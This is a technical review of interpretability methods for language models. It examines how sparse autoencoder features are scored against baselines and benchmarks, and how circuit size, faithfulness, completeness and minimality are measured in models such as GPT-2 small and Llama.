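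The ordinary SAE's interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence that it found the right directions, because a baseline SAE that couldn't choose its directions freely scored 0.87. Chance is 0.5, so the ordinary SAE gets 80% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and the baseline gets 74%. The ordinary SAE closes 0.03 of the baseline's remaining 0.13 gap, or about 23%. On a test with 100 texts, that is three more correct answers.

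How damaging this is depends on how random the baseline is. Each unit in the Soft-Frozen Decoder must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. It can then have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could raise a unit's cosine with a real feature from about 0.02 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any unit can match a given feature's direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$, but this doesn't rule out a partial match.

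The encoder also trains freely in both decoder baselines, and it alone determines when a unit is active. An interpretability score computed from activations can therefore be high even when the decoder directions are wrong, as long as the activations still make sense. Freezing the encoder instead randomises what the units respond to, and this lowered the score a lot, as it should. Only about 30% of the units in one SAE design then scored above 0.7.

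No single baseline matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored only 0.66 on sparse probing, and the Frozen Decoder scored only 0.55 on causal editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, ordinary SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, nearly all the editing scores, including those of ordinary SAEs, were around 0.5. An edit that did nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others. We can therefore learn little from the editing comparisons in that layer and in Llama about whether learned directions matter.

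The right baseline also depends on the claim. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an automated interpretability score of 0.866 for the neurons of a language model designed to have few active neurons, compared with 0.565 to 0.667 for ordinary dense models. This is good evidence that the sparse design makes neurons easier to describe. Measuring how much of the 0.866 comes from training would require scoring an untrained copy of the sparse model.

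### Data with known features

With artificial data, researchers can compare an SAE's directions with the correct ones. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units to match the data.

When all the features were equally common, a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine above 0.8 with any unit. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

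The researchers doubt that Top-k's advantage carries over to language models, because its frozen baselines also did well on Gemma. But their main argument is that the usual scores can't distinguish true features from random directions. If that's right, the baselines' results don't justify the doubt, because Top-k could be recovering many of Gemma's features without this affecting the scores.

The features in this test were independent, which is unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have 4,096 units, too few to represent every feature. To measure recovery, the benchmark pairs units with true features one to one and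 averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The one-to-one pairing prevents two copies of the same unit from both getting credit for one feature.

No SAE design came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested subsets of their units to work on their own, recovered features best even though they reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active units one at a time, improved their reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

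Korznikov and colleagues got a different ranking when they ran their own four designs on this benchmark, with Top-k first and Matryoshka last. They used other settings and another measure of recovery, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Their results also support reconstruction as a measure more than their argument does. Across eight SAEs, better reconstruction went with better recovery, with only one pair out of order. But the absolute values were misleading, since one SAE explained 84% of the variance while its average best cosine with the true features was 0.38. Reconstruction may help rank similar SAEs, but a high value doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features.

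### Feature splitting and absorption

Trees of features can cause *absorption*, in which a specific unit takes over some of a general unit's cases, as the "elephant" unit did with the "begins with e" unit. A small calculation shows why training encourages this.

Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions $d$ and $g$ of length 1, and a mention of a golden retriever produces the activation vector $d + g$. An SAE with one unit for each direction needs both units, each with an activation of 1. If the retriever unit instead points along $(d+g)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the vector alone with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally good, but the number of active units falls from two to one, and the sum of activations in the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The "dog" unit is now inactive on golden retrievers, and the retriever unit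 has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $g$.

Automated scores can easily miss this. If golden retrievers account for 5% of the mentions of dogs, the description "dogs" still fits every text on which the general unit is active. A random sample of 100 inactive texts will probably mention no golden retrievers, so the description could get a nearly perfect detection score. But anyone who used the unit to find mentions of dogs would miss every golden retriever.

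In *feature splitting*, several more specific units in a larger dictionary replace one unit from a smaller dictionary. A "dog" unit might become separate units for retrievers, poodles and terriers. Each could score higher than the old unit because its inputs are more alike. Some purposes need the finer detail, so splitting is not necessarily a mistake, but the average score could rise while the dictionary loses its one unit for detecting dogs in general.

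The Matryoshka design probably helps here. Its training objective adds up the reconstruction errors of the first few units alone, then of a larger set, and so on. If the first set includes the "dog" unit but not the retriever unit, the "dog" unit has to help reconstruct golden retrievers, and the loss rises if it doesn't activate on them. This may partly explain why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found good recovery together with poor reconstruction.

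### Whether different seeds give the same features

When the true features are unknown, researchers can train the same SAE twice from different random starting weights and compare the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that such runs share only about 30% of their features. Other researchers have proposed routinely reporting this consistency, using a matching method like SynthSAEBench's but with a second SAE in place of the true features.

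A low overlap doesn't prove that the other 70% are meaningless. If a model has many more features than an SAE has units, two SAEs could find different real ones. If each run found a random 30% of the model's features, the runs would share about 30% of what they found. But the artificial data suggest that SAEs are much more likely to find features that occur often, so we would expect two successful runs to overlap by much more than chance.

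Another possible reason that different seeds produce different dictionaries is that directions stay close to where they start. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues examined, most of the improvement in reconstruction came in the first 5% of training, while most directions had barely moved.

High overlap between seeds makes it less likely that a feature is an accident of one run, but the feature could still be an artefact of the training objective. Training rewards absorption whatever the starting weights, so two SAEs could easily learn the same "dogs except golden retrievers" unit.

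### SAEBench and its reliability

SAEBench includes a detection test and several tests of usefulness. Chanin audited six of its measures by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking them during training and, where possible, comparing them with known features in artificial data.

Sparse probing tracked true recovery fairly well. On artificial tasks that mixed features inside and outside the SAE's expected range, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 to 0.82, depending on how many units the classifier could use. Sparse probing is less useful for comparing good SAEs. On easier tasks, nearly all the trained SAEs had a probing accuracy above 0.99, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

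Two other measures did badly. *Spurious correlation removal* trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, and tests whether ablating the units most associated with gender removes the bias. With 500 units ablated, its correlation with true recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. With 10 units ablated, the correlation was positive, but a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. *Targeted probe perturbation* tests whether ablating the units for one class, such as a profession, leaves classifiers for the other classes intact. With 10 units ablated, its scores had about zero correlation with how well the SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 500 units ablated, scores on both measures got worse as the SAEs trained.

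The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839 and was stable when Chanin repeated it with different random samples. Differences of more than about 0.016 between two single runs were statistically reliable. By that standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 in the frozen-baseline experiment is probably real, although that experiment used only 200 units per SAE, so it may have been noisier. Chanin couldn't compare this score with known features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

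The audit also shows that these scores are less useful for choosing between similar SAEs. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the measures agreed moderately on how to rank them, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka design, the average was 0.08. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those measured reconstruction, and none was automated interpretability. A researcher who tests several similar SAEs once each and picks the highest score may mostly be selecting for chance differences between random seeds.

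### AxBench and the dispute over steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether SAE features can detect concepts in text and steer a model towards them. Their concepts were automatic descriptions of SAE features, 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including difficult cases that use an ambiguous word in the wrong sense.

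To test steering, the researchers added a method's direction to the model's activations while it responded to an instruction. A judge model gave the response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
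|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE unit chosen by its automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This simple method beat the SAEs on both tasks. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, scored 0.615 on steering.

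The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to feature scores. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the SAE unit that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse. The linear classifier was likewise among the best detectors and the worst at steering. Success at detection needn't carry over to steering, because an SAE detects a concept with its encoder and steers with its decoder.

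The low detection score of the original SAE units is also a reason to be cautious about automatic descriptions, since each concept came from the description of the unit being tested. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the descriptions, which they say often focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels make SAEs much more competitive. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for SAE units that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. After discarding rare tags and units with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs of unit and tag for each site. On several sites, steering with these units did about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, though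 prompting was still better.

Steering got only modestly worse without the filter for effects on the output, when units were chosen by their activations alone. The selected units also steered better than random ones when both kept their old automatic descriptions, so the improvement didn't come only from the new labels. This is evidence that a good match between a unit's inputs and a concept can predict how well the unit steers.

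The way Jørgensen and Hansen measured the match may explain why they found this and AxBench didn't. They penalised false positives heavily, as if each tag applied to only one post in 1,000. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose units by their AUC on a balanced set of examples, which understates the problem of false positives in ordinary text.

But the two papers also set different tasks. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well each method can steer towards it. The reply searches many combinations of units and tags, keeps the best 50 and tests whether those work. Its tags are often simpler than the AxBench concepts, and prompting did better with them too. The LoRA figure comes from the original concepts, so it might also have been higher on the tags. The claim in the reply's title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is therefore stronger than the comparison with LoRA supports.

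Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept, so this can't explain the difference. More likely, some SAE units work well for steering and many don't. A strict match with human labels helps identify the good ones, which a high average score for the whole dictionary can't do.

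## How the size of a circuit is counted

Researchers explain a behaviour by connecting features into a circuit, and they most often measure the circuit by its size. A circuit with 30 edges is easier to check than one with 30,000, so if two circuits reproduce a model's behaviour equally well, most researchers prefer the smaller one. But the sizes are comparable only if both circuits come from the same graph, because the researcher decides what counts as a node and an edge.

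The invented circuit for verb agreement kept five of 26 possible edges, or 19%. Those edges were counted with a single input for each attention head, but a head uses the residual stream in three ways. Its query determines what it looks for, its keys determine which positions match, and its values determine what it copies from them. If every head has three separate inputs, the same model has 46 possible edges. If M1 affects only H3's values, the circuit still has five edges, or 11% of the new total.

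### The edges of GPT-2 small

Circuit researchers have studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, more than any other model. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that it has 32,491 edges. In this count, the nodes are the encoded input, each head, each MLP and the output, and every head has separate query, key and value inputs.

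Number the layers $b$ from 0 to 11. Each earlier layer adds 13 components to the residual stream, so the heads in layer $b$ can receive something from $1 + 13b$ sources, including the encoded input. The layer has 12 heads with three inputs each, which makes 36 inputs. The MLP comes after the heads and can also use their outputs, so it has $13 + 13b$ sources. The output can receive something from the encoded input and all 156 components. The total is

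$$36\sum_{b=0}^{11}(1+13b) \;+\; \sum_{b=0}^{11}(13+13b) \;+\; 157 \;=\; 31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 \;=\; 32{,}491$$

More than 96% of the edges lead into attention heads, mostly because of the decision to count three inputs for each.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives a total of 32,923 for the same model, which is 432 more. This total probably also includes the three connections from each head's query, key and value to the head's own output, which add up to 432 across the 144 heads. The same rule exactly reproduces the paper's totals for two smaller models, 1,377 and 305. The 1.3% difference is harmless here, but other counting choices matter far more.

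### What counts as a node

The table shows how many edges GPT-2 small has if we keep the same rules about which components can affect each other but change the nodes.

| Nodes, besides the input and output | Number of nodes | Possible edges |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention layers and MLPs | 24 | 325 |
| Heads, with one input each, and MLPs | 156 | 11,611 |
| Heads, with three inputs each, and MLPs | 156 | 32,491 |
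| Heads, with three inputs each, and single MLP neurons | 37,008 | 633,131,425 |

The last row has about five times as many edges as the model has weights. This is possible because an edge between two neurons represents the effect of one neuron's output on the other through all 768 coordinates of the residual stream, not a single weight. If a researcher instead counts individual weights as edges, keeping one whole neuron adds 1,536 edges, 768 on the way in and 768 on the way out. Counting weights is practical mainly in models trained to have very few nonzero weights.

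When the nodes are SAE features, the number of possible nodes depends on the size of the dictionary. A circuit of 100 features would contain 0.01% of the features in the smallest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained and 0.0003% of those in the largest.

Researchers can also treat a component at each token position as a separate node. This makes the graph grow with the length of the prompt, but it can show details that a smaller graph leaves out. Conmy and colleagues studied a small model that completes Python documentation, in which one attention head does two different jobs at different positions. Their graph had only one node for that head, so it couldn't separate the jobs.

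Even when researchers agree on the nodes, they may count different edges. For the same Python task, earlier work had found a circuit of eight heads by hand. Counting every possible connection among those heads gives 464 edges, while counting only the connections that the earlier researchers thought important gives 37.

A circuit's size as a percentage of the model also depends on what is counted. In *indirect object identification* (IOI), a standard test task, a model has to work out who receives something. For example, it should continue "Anna and Tom met for lunch, and Anna passed the salt to" with "Tom". The circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small contains 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%. When Conmy and colleagues wrote out the same circuit as edges and included the MLPs, it had 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total.

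### How extraction methods set the size

Most circuits now come from automated searches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition to find circuits, describes two typical stages, in which a method scores every component or connection and then selects some of them. The researcher usually controls the circuit's size through a setting in the selection stage.

ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' method, combines the two stages in a greedy search. It starts at the output and works backwards through the graph, testing one edge at a time. For each edge, it replaces the signal with its value from a *corrupted* prompt, a similar prompt that doesn't lead to the same answer. It then measures the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the remaining circuit, which is 0 when they are identical. If the replacement raises the divergence by less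 than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

The threshold strongly affects a circuit's size. In the Python model, which has 1,377 edges, ACDC kept 258 with $\tau = 0.005$ and 34 with $\tau = 0.095$. The smaller circuit matched the model's predictions much less closely, with a KL divergence of 1.2 instead of 0.33. The choice of metric and the values that replace removed signals also affect size. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit gap between right and wrong answers instead of the KL divergence, with $\tau = 0.067$, ACDC kept 98 edges. When they also replaced removed signals with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, it kept 177.

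ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which takes too long for large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all edges at once with a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the normal prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

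$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

where the gradient $\nabla_v L$ says how quickly the loss changes as the input to $v$ changes. The researcher sorts the edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top $k$. The size is therefore an input to the method.

EAP assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two prompts, which is often wrong. On the Python task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of actually replacing the edges. An edge can also score zero because the loss is flat at the normal prompt, even if replacing the edge's whole signal would change the loss a lot. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several inputs (five in their experiments) between the corrupted prompt and the normal one.

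Hanna and colleagues tried circuits of many sizes, from 30 edges to 1,000, or 2,000 if necessary. They aimed for a circuit that had 1–2% of the model's edges, about 325 to 650, and kept at least 85% of its performance. These goals are reasonable, but they mean that a reported size of 2% of the edges partly reflects the researchers' target.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced *Edge Pruning* in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). The method learns which edges to keep. It keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each edge a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 passes on the normal signal, 0 passes on the corrupted signal, and values in between mix the two. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the original model's while pushing the share of removed edges towards a target. Afterwards, the method rounds each mask to 0 or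 1.

Training usually stops short of the target sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting the target above 100%, and they used 120% for their largest model. The researcher can also control the circuit's size by changing the rounding threshold.

On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit that was 98.8% sparse, meaning that it left out 98.8% of GPT-2 small's edges. It reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as an ACDC circuit that was 96.8% sparse. Although the sparsities differ by only two percentage points, the Edge Pruning circuit has roughly 390 edges and the ACDC circuit has roughly 1,040. Bhaskar and colleagues give the reduction as 2.65-fold.

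Sparsity is even harder to interpret in a large model. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to Code Llama-13B, a programming model from Meta, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They count 3,872,820 edges in this model. A circuit that is 99.96% sparse therefore has about

$$0.0004 \times 3{,}872{,}820 \approx 1{,}549$$

edges. The actual circuit, for prompts that included worked examples, had 1,464, and the difference is due to rounding. In GPT-2 small, the same sparsity would leave 13 edges.

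The total of 3,872,820 also uses a slightly different counting rule. Adapting the formula for GPT-2 small to Code Llama's 40 layers of 40 heads gives 3,877,661 edges, or 3,872,820 if we leave out all the edges from the encoded input.

The circuit for prompts that gave an instruction without examples had 1,041 edges, the same number as the hand-found IOI circuit. That is 3% of the edges in GPT-2 small but less than 0.03% of those in Code Llama. The number is more relevant than the percentage to a person trying to understand the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues say that circuits with over 1,000 edges are still difficult to interpret, and they explained only a small part of the circuit for prompts with examples. That circuit contains two attention heads that seem to work together to evaluate an operation such as "a and b".

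*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that no method is rewarded for a lucky choice of size. One of its scores is the area under a curve that plots how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour against the share of edges kept. But half of the horizontal axis lies above 50% of the edges, so the area depends much more on huge circuits than on ones that a person could study.

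### Why a reported size is an upper bound

The size of a circuit found by a search is an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that meets the same standard, because the search doesn't rule out smaller ones. For example, ACDC found a circuit of about 1,040 edges for IOI, and Edge Pruning later found one less than half as large.

A greedy search can miss a smaller circuit even if it tests every edge correctly. Suppose a model can send the plural mark to the output by a direct route with one edge or an indirect route with three, and either route is enough. If the search tests the direct edge first, it removes that edge because the indirect route still works. It then has to keep the other three edges. The resulting circuit is *minimal*, because no smaller part of it works alone, but it isn't the *minimum*, which has one edge.

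The search may not find a minimal circuit. If one head raises the logit for "are" by 2 and another lowers it by 2, ACDC may keep both because removing either one alone changes the prediction, even though removing both would not.

Testing every subset of edges would solve the problem in a tiny model. The agreement model has 26 edges and so about 67 million subsets, which a computer could work through. For GPT-2 small, the number of subsets has 9,781 digits, so testing them all is infeasible.

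In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) investigated whether a cleverer method could avoid this search. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and defined a circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are removed. They proved that deciding whether such a circuit exists with at most a given number of neurons is *NP-complete*, even for a single input. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to work on all possible inputs, the problem belongs to a class that most of them believe is harder still.

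Limiting the number of layers doesn't make the smallest circuit easy to find, and neither does accepting an approximate answer, at least in the ways that Adolfi and colleagues considered. For instance, unless standard assumptions in computer science are wrong, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues found an easier goal, a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it. Such a circuit can be found by removing neurons one at a time. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so the behaviour must break at some step. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal, though it may still contain many unnecessary neurons. They argue that ACDC is well suited to finding these circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems.

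These proofs concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes small circuits easier to find, though Adolfi et al. think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The proofs also require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, whereas researchers usually accept an approximate match. A search can still succeed on easy cases. Conmy et al. tested ACDC, and Bhaskar et al. tested Edge Pruning, on two very small transformers that other researchers had built from known programs. The correct circuits in these transformers have 10 and 15 edges. Edge Pruning found both circuits exactly, as did ACDC when it replaced removed signals with zeros.

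In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true size of the circuit for a task. If a search finds a larger circuit for one task than for another, the first task may involve more of the model, or the search may have done worse on it.

### Neurons and SAE features as nodes

Researchers long assumed that circuits of neurons would be much larger than circuits of SAE features, because a feature might be spread over many neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits are about as small, partly because they changed what they counted as a neuron and partly because they used a better search.

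In one experiment, researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and four types of sentence that test verb agreement. For each choice of what to treat as a node, they ranked the nodes by estimated effect, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. They then counted how many nodes the circuit needed to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb.

Earlier comparisons had treated each coordinate of an MLP's output as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units inside the MLP, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. For example, if one hidden unit were responsible for the whole behaviour, a circuit of hidden units would have one node. But the vector that unit adds to the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates in this model, so a circuit of output coordinates could need thousands of nodes.

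When Arora and colleagues estimated effects in the usual way, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations while it computes the gradient. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost eliminated it. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and each is counted separately at every token position. Since the model and its neurons were the same under both methods, the remaining gap had come from the method used to find the circuits.

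This removes a common argument for SAEs, that circuits of neurons are too large to be useful. It doesn't show that neurons are the best units, since a better search might also find smaller SAE circuits.

These circuits have many more edges than nodes. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and removed edges between them. They needed about 100,000 edges to reproduce just over 80% of the behaviour. A paper could therefore truthfully describe a verb-agreement circuit as having hundreds of nodes or a hundred thousand edges.

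Researchers may also simplify a circuit after finding it. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that were important when Llama answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. A reader can follow the six groups, but the evidence for them doesn't show what the other 234 neurons do. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

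### Costs that the count omits

Counting nodes treats every node as equally simple. An MLP in GPT-2 small counts as one node in most of the circuits above, although it contains 3,072 neurons. A researcher could even treat the entire model as a single node. This circuit would have a size of one and reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, but it would explain nothing.

An SAE also fails to reconstruct part of the activations, and this part, the *error term*, may matter for the behaviour. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, an SAE circuit could include an error term as a node if its estimated effect was large enough. That node counts the same as a feature for plural nouns, but it is a vector of 4,096 numbers with no interpretation. A circuit of 199 features and one error term has 200 nodes even if the error term accounts for most of the circuit's effect on the behaviour. Circuits of neurons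 have no error term of this kind, so a comparison between an SAE circuit and a neuron circuit of equal size slightly favours the neurons.

*Description length*, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down, could account for these factors. Adolfi and colleagues describe the smallest sufficient circuit as the "shortest description" of which neurons suffice for a behaviour. This is right if every neuron takes the same number of bits to describe. Otherwise, a slightly larger circuit of simpler parts could have a shorter description.

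Part of the description has to say which components belong to the circuit. Choosing $k$ of $N$ components takes

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k}$$

bits. For the IOI circuit, specifying 26 of 144 heads takes about 95 bits, while specifying 1,041 of 32,491 edges takes about 6,600. The list of edges contains more information, but much of it is repetitive. Conmy and colleagues generated many of the edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in another. A description can state that rule once, so its length reflects a regularity that the number of edges misses.

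A full description of a circuit would also have to include what each component does and corrections for any errors in the circuit's predictions. The description of the one-node circuit would then be very long, because its only node is the whole model. The description of an SAE circuit would have to include its features' directions, which aren't part of the original model. In Llama, each feature has one vector of 4,096 numbers in the encoder and another in the decoder, so 200 features from one SAE would add about 1.6 million numbers.

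A researcher could greatly shorten this description by writing "plural nouns" instead of listing the numbers, but the phrase would predict the feature's activations less accurately, so more bits would be needed to correct the mistakes. The length would also depend on the vocabulary: someone who can use the word "plural" could describe M1's role in a few words, while someone who could only list tokens might need thousands.

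## Whether a small circuit does what the model does

A circuit's size means little without its faithfulness, because the smallest possible circuit keeps no components and reproduces none of the model's behaviour. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure faithfulness, and further tests for what faithfulness misses. Many of these ideas come from work on the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small.

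### The IOI circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues found this circuit by hand (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). Their prompts resembled the earlier sentence about Anna passing the salt to Tom, and came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

They concluded that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. The circuit's 26 attention heads fall into seven groups:

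- *Duplicate token heads* detect, at the second "Anna", that the name has already occurred. *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* together produce a similar signal by another route.
- *S-inhibition heads* carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to "Anna".
- *Name mover heads* copy the remaining name, "Tom", to the output.
- *Negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to.
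- *Backup name mover heads* take over the copying if the name movers stop working.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup name movers. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit gap between the names fell by only 5%.

To test the circuit, they ablated every head outside it, and also the circuit's own heads at token positions where those heads had no assigned role. They replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts that used the same template but three unrelated names, which removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information that a name should come next. They left all the MLPs intact, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Their results therefore describe 26 heads together with every MLP in GPT-2.

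### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit gap when a researcher ablates everything outside circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ the gap for the full model. A circuit is *faithful* if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the IOI circuit the difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the gap.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask whether the circuit and the model still match after losing the same components. A circuit is *complete* if, for every set $K$ of its components,

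$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. (The symbol $\setminus$ means "without".) In the example, let $K$ be the one route in the circuit. Removing it leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still has the other route, so the circuit is incomplete.

A *minimal* circuit has no unnecessary components. Removing components one at a time isn't a good enough test, because if a circuit contains both routes, neither will seem necessary. Wang and colleagues instead require that for every component $v$ there is some set $K$ of other components for which

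$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. If $K$ is the second route, removing a component of the first now destroys the behaviour.

Testing every possible $K$ would take too much computation, so the paper tested a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences between the circuit and the model. But a greedy search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's gap. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and the paper has no explanation for them. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, although some had an effect of only about 1% of the model's gap.

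Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer of the heads that detect duplicates. Its logit gap was within 0.1 of the model's, so it was smaller and more faithful than the full circuit. Anyone who judged circuits only on size and faithfulness would choose it, even though it leaves out heads that affect the model's answer. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that it was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

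The proposed algorithm picks the name that occurs only once, so it also implies that repeating the right name should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the wrong name. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but the result is still useful evidence for the algorithm that measuring faithfulness on the original prompts could not have provided.

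### Comparing sizes at equal faithfulness

The verb agreement circuit reproduces 90% of the model's logit gap with five edges. Suppose it would still reproduce 85% without the edge from H3 to the output. It would then need only four edges to meet an 85% standard, rather than the five it needs for 90%. A circuit's size is therefore informative only when reported with the standard the circuit meets, as in "the smallest circuit we found that reproduces at least 85% of the gap".

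Comparisons between methods also have to account for faithfulness. Edge Pruning found a smaller IOI circuit than ACDC did, but this was an improvement only because the circuit was about as faithful. Searches that strongly favor small circuits can return ones that don't behave like the model, and repeated searches can return different circuits.

### Circuits that pass for the wrong reasons

The formulas for completeness and minimality don't always match the ideas behind them. Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin showed this in a LessWrong post from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24. In one of their examples, a model adds up the outputs of three nodes. One node does the task perfectly, and the other two always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Ablating a node sets its output to zero, so ablating only one of those two makes the answer wrong.

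| Circuit | Performance | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1 and −1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The circuit of A and +1 is incomplete, but removing a node makes it complete. This happens because $K$ can be the empty set, which makes the completeness formula the same as the faithfulness formula. Any unfaithful circuit therefore counts as incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra node.

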